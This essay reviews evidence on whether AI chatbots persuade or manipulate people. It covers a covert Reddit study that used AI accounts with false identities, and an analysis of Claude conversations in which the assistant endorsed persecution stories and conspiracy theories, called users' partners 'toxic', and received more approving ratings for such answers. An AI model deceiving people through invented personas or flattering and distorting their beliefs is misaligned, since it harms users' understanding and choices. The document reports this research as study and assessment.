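How much weight this deserves depends on the chance that researchers would have noticed an effect. Suppose you think it equally likely that chatbots do or don't change many votes in private. If they did, and researchers had a one in five chance of finding out, then finding nothing should lower your estimate from 50% to about 44%. If researchers had a nine in ten chance, it should fall to about 9%. (This assumes that they never detect an effect that isn't there.)

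The reply is therefore strong for private chats but weak for public posts, where an operation that persuaded many people would probably leave shares, comments and imitators. It also gives no reason to think private persuasion is common, only a reason why we might not know if it were.

A covert test on Reddit is some evidence against the sceptics' view. Researchers in Zurich ran anonymous AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Their false identities included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch argues that the lies make the test more realistic, since people who want to manipulate others will lie too. But the users had come to the forum asking for arguments, so the test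 doesn't measure whether an AI can get people's attention in the first place. Linch still puts more weight on the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and guesses that current AI is less persuasive overall than a typical professional.

### What real conversations show

AI companies can study some of the conversations that outsiders can't see. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for situational disempowerment, which happens when an interaction makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values.

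In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species, pressure her into the view that the economy should come first, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks. Only the first two change her mind, so the study covers more than persuasion.

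It also covers less, because sound advice that changed somebody's mind wouldn't count, so AI systems could influence people a great deal even if the rate of disempowerment is low.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. The same rate across all chatbot use would still affect many people. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users in the feedback data gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

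The word "potential" matters here because a transcript rarely shows whether the user ignored a bad answer or acted on it later. Sharma and colleagues did find some cases of actual harm. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them, and others regretted sending messages it had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In the feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude, the people who leave feedback, or both may have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

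The researchers judged each conversation separately. If a user's opinion moved by half a point in each of 40 conversations, the total would be 20 points, but no single transcript would look unusual. As with any transcripts, it is also hard to spot what the chatbot left out. The sample includes only Claude's users, so it can't show what a campaign's own chatbot does.

### The international assessment

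The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that real-world use of AI to influence people is "documented but not yet widespread". It finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is common, or that it works better than what people write themselves. The documented cases include scams, political operations and users who became dependent on companion apps. The report also notes that companies have begun to put sponsored content in chats.

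Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated. This figure excludes private conversations and any AI writing that nobody recognised. AI-written consumer complaints were an estimated nine percentage points more likely to win compensation, which is more direct evidence of influence because companies were deciding whether to pay real money. However, people who use AI to write complaints may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

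The report offers reasons why persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory, including the cost of reaching people and the more serious consequences of being wrong. It came out in February 2026, before the midterms and before the experiments with champion debaters were published. It leaves open whether the effects will stay small, saying they could grow sharply as people come to depend on AI systems, or level off because of the obstacles to persuading people in ordinary life.

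A campaign could test some of this by using its chatbot in a random half of precincts and comparing the official results, which would measure votes instead of intentions. But an effect of 34 people in a million would be too small to detect. General-purpose assistants are harder to test because anyone can use them, which leaves no unexposed precincts for comparison. Researchers could pay a random group to stop asking chatbots about politics for six months, but they would have to trust the participants to comply.
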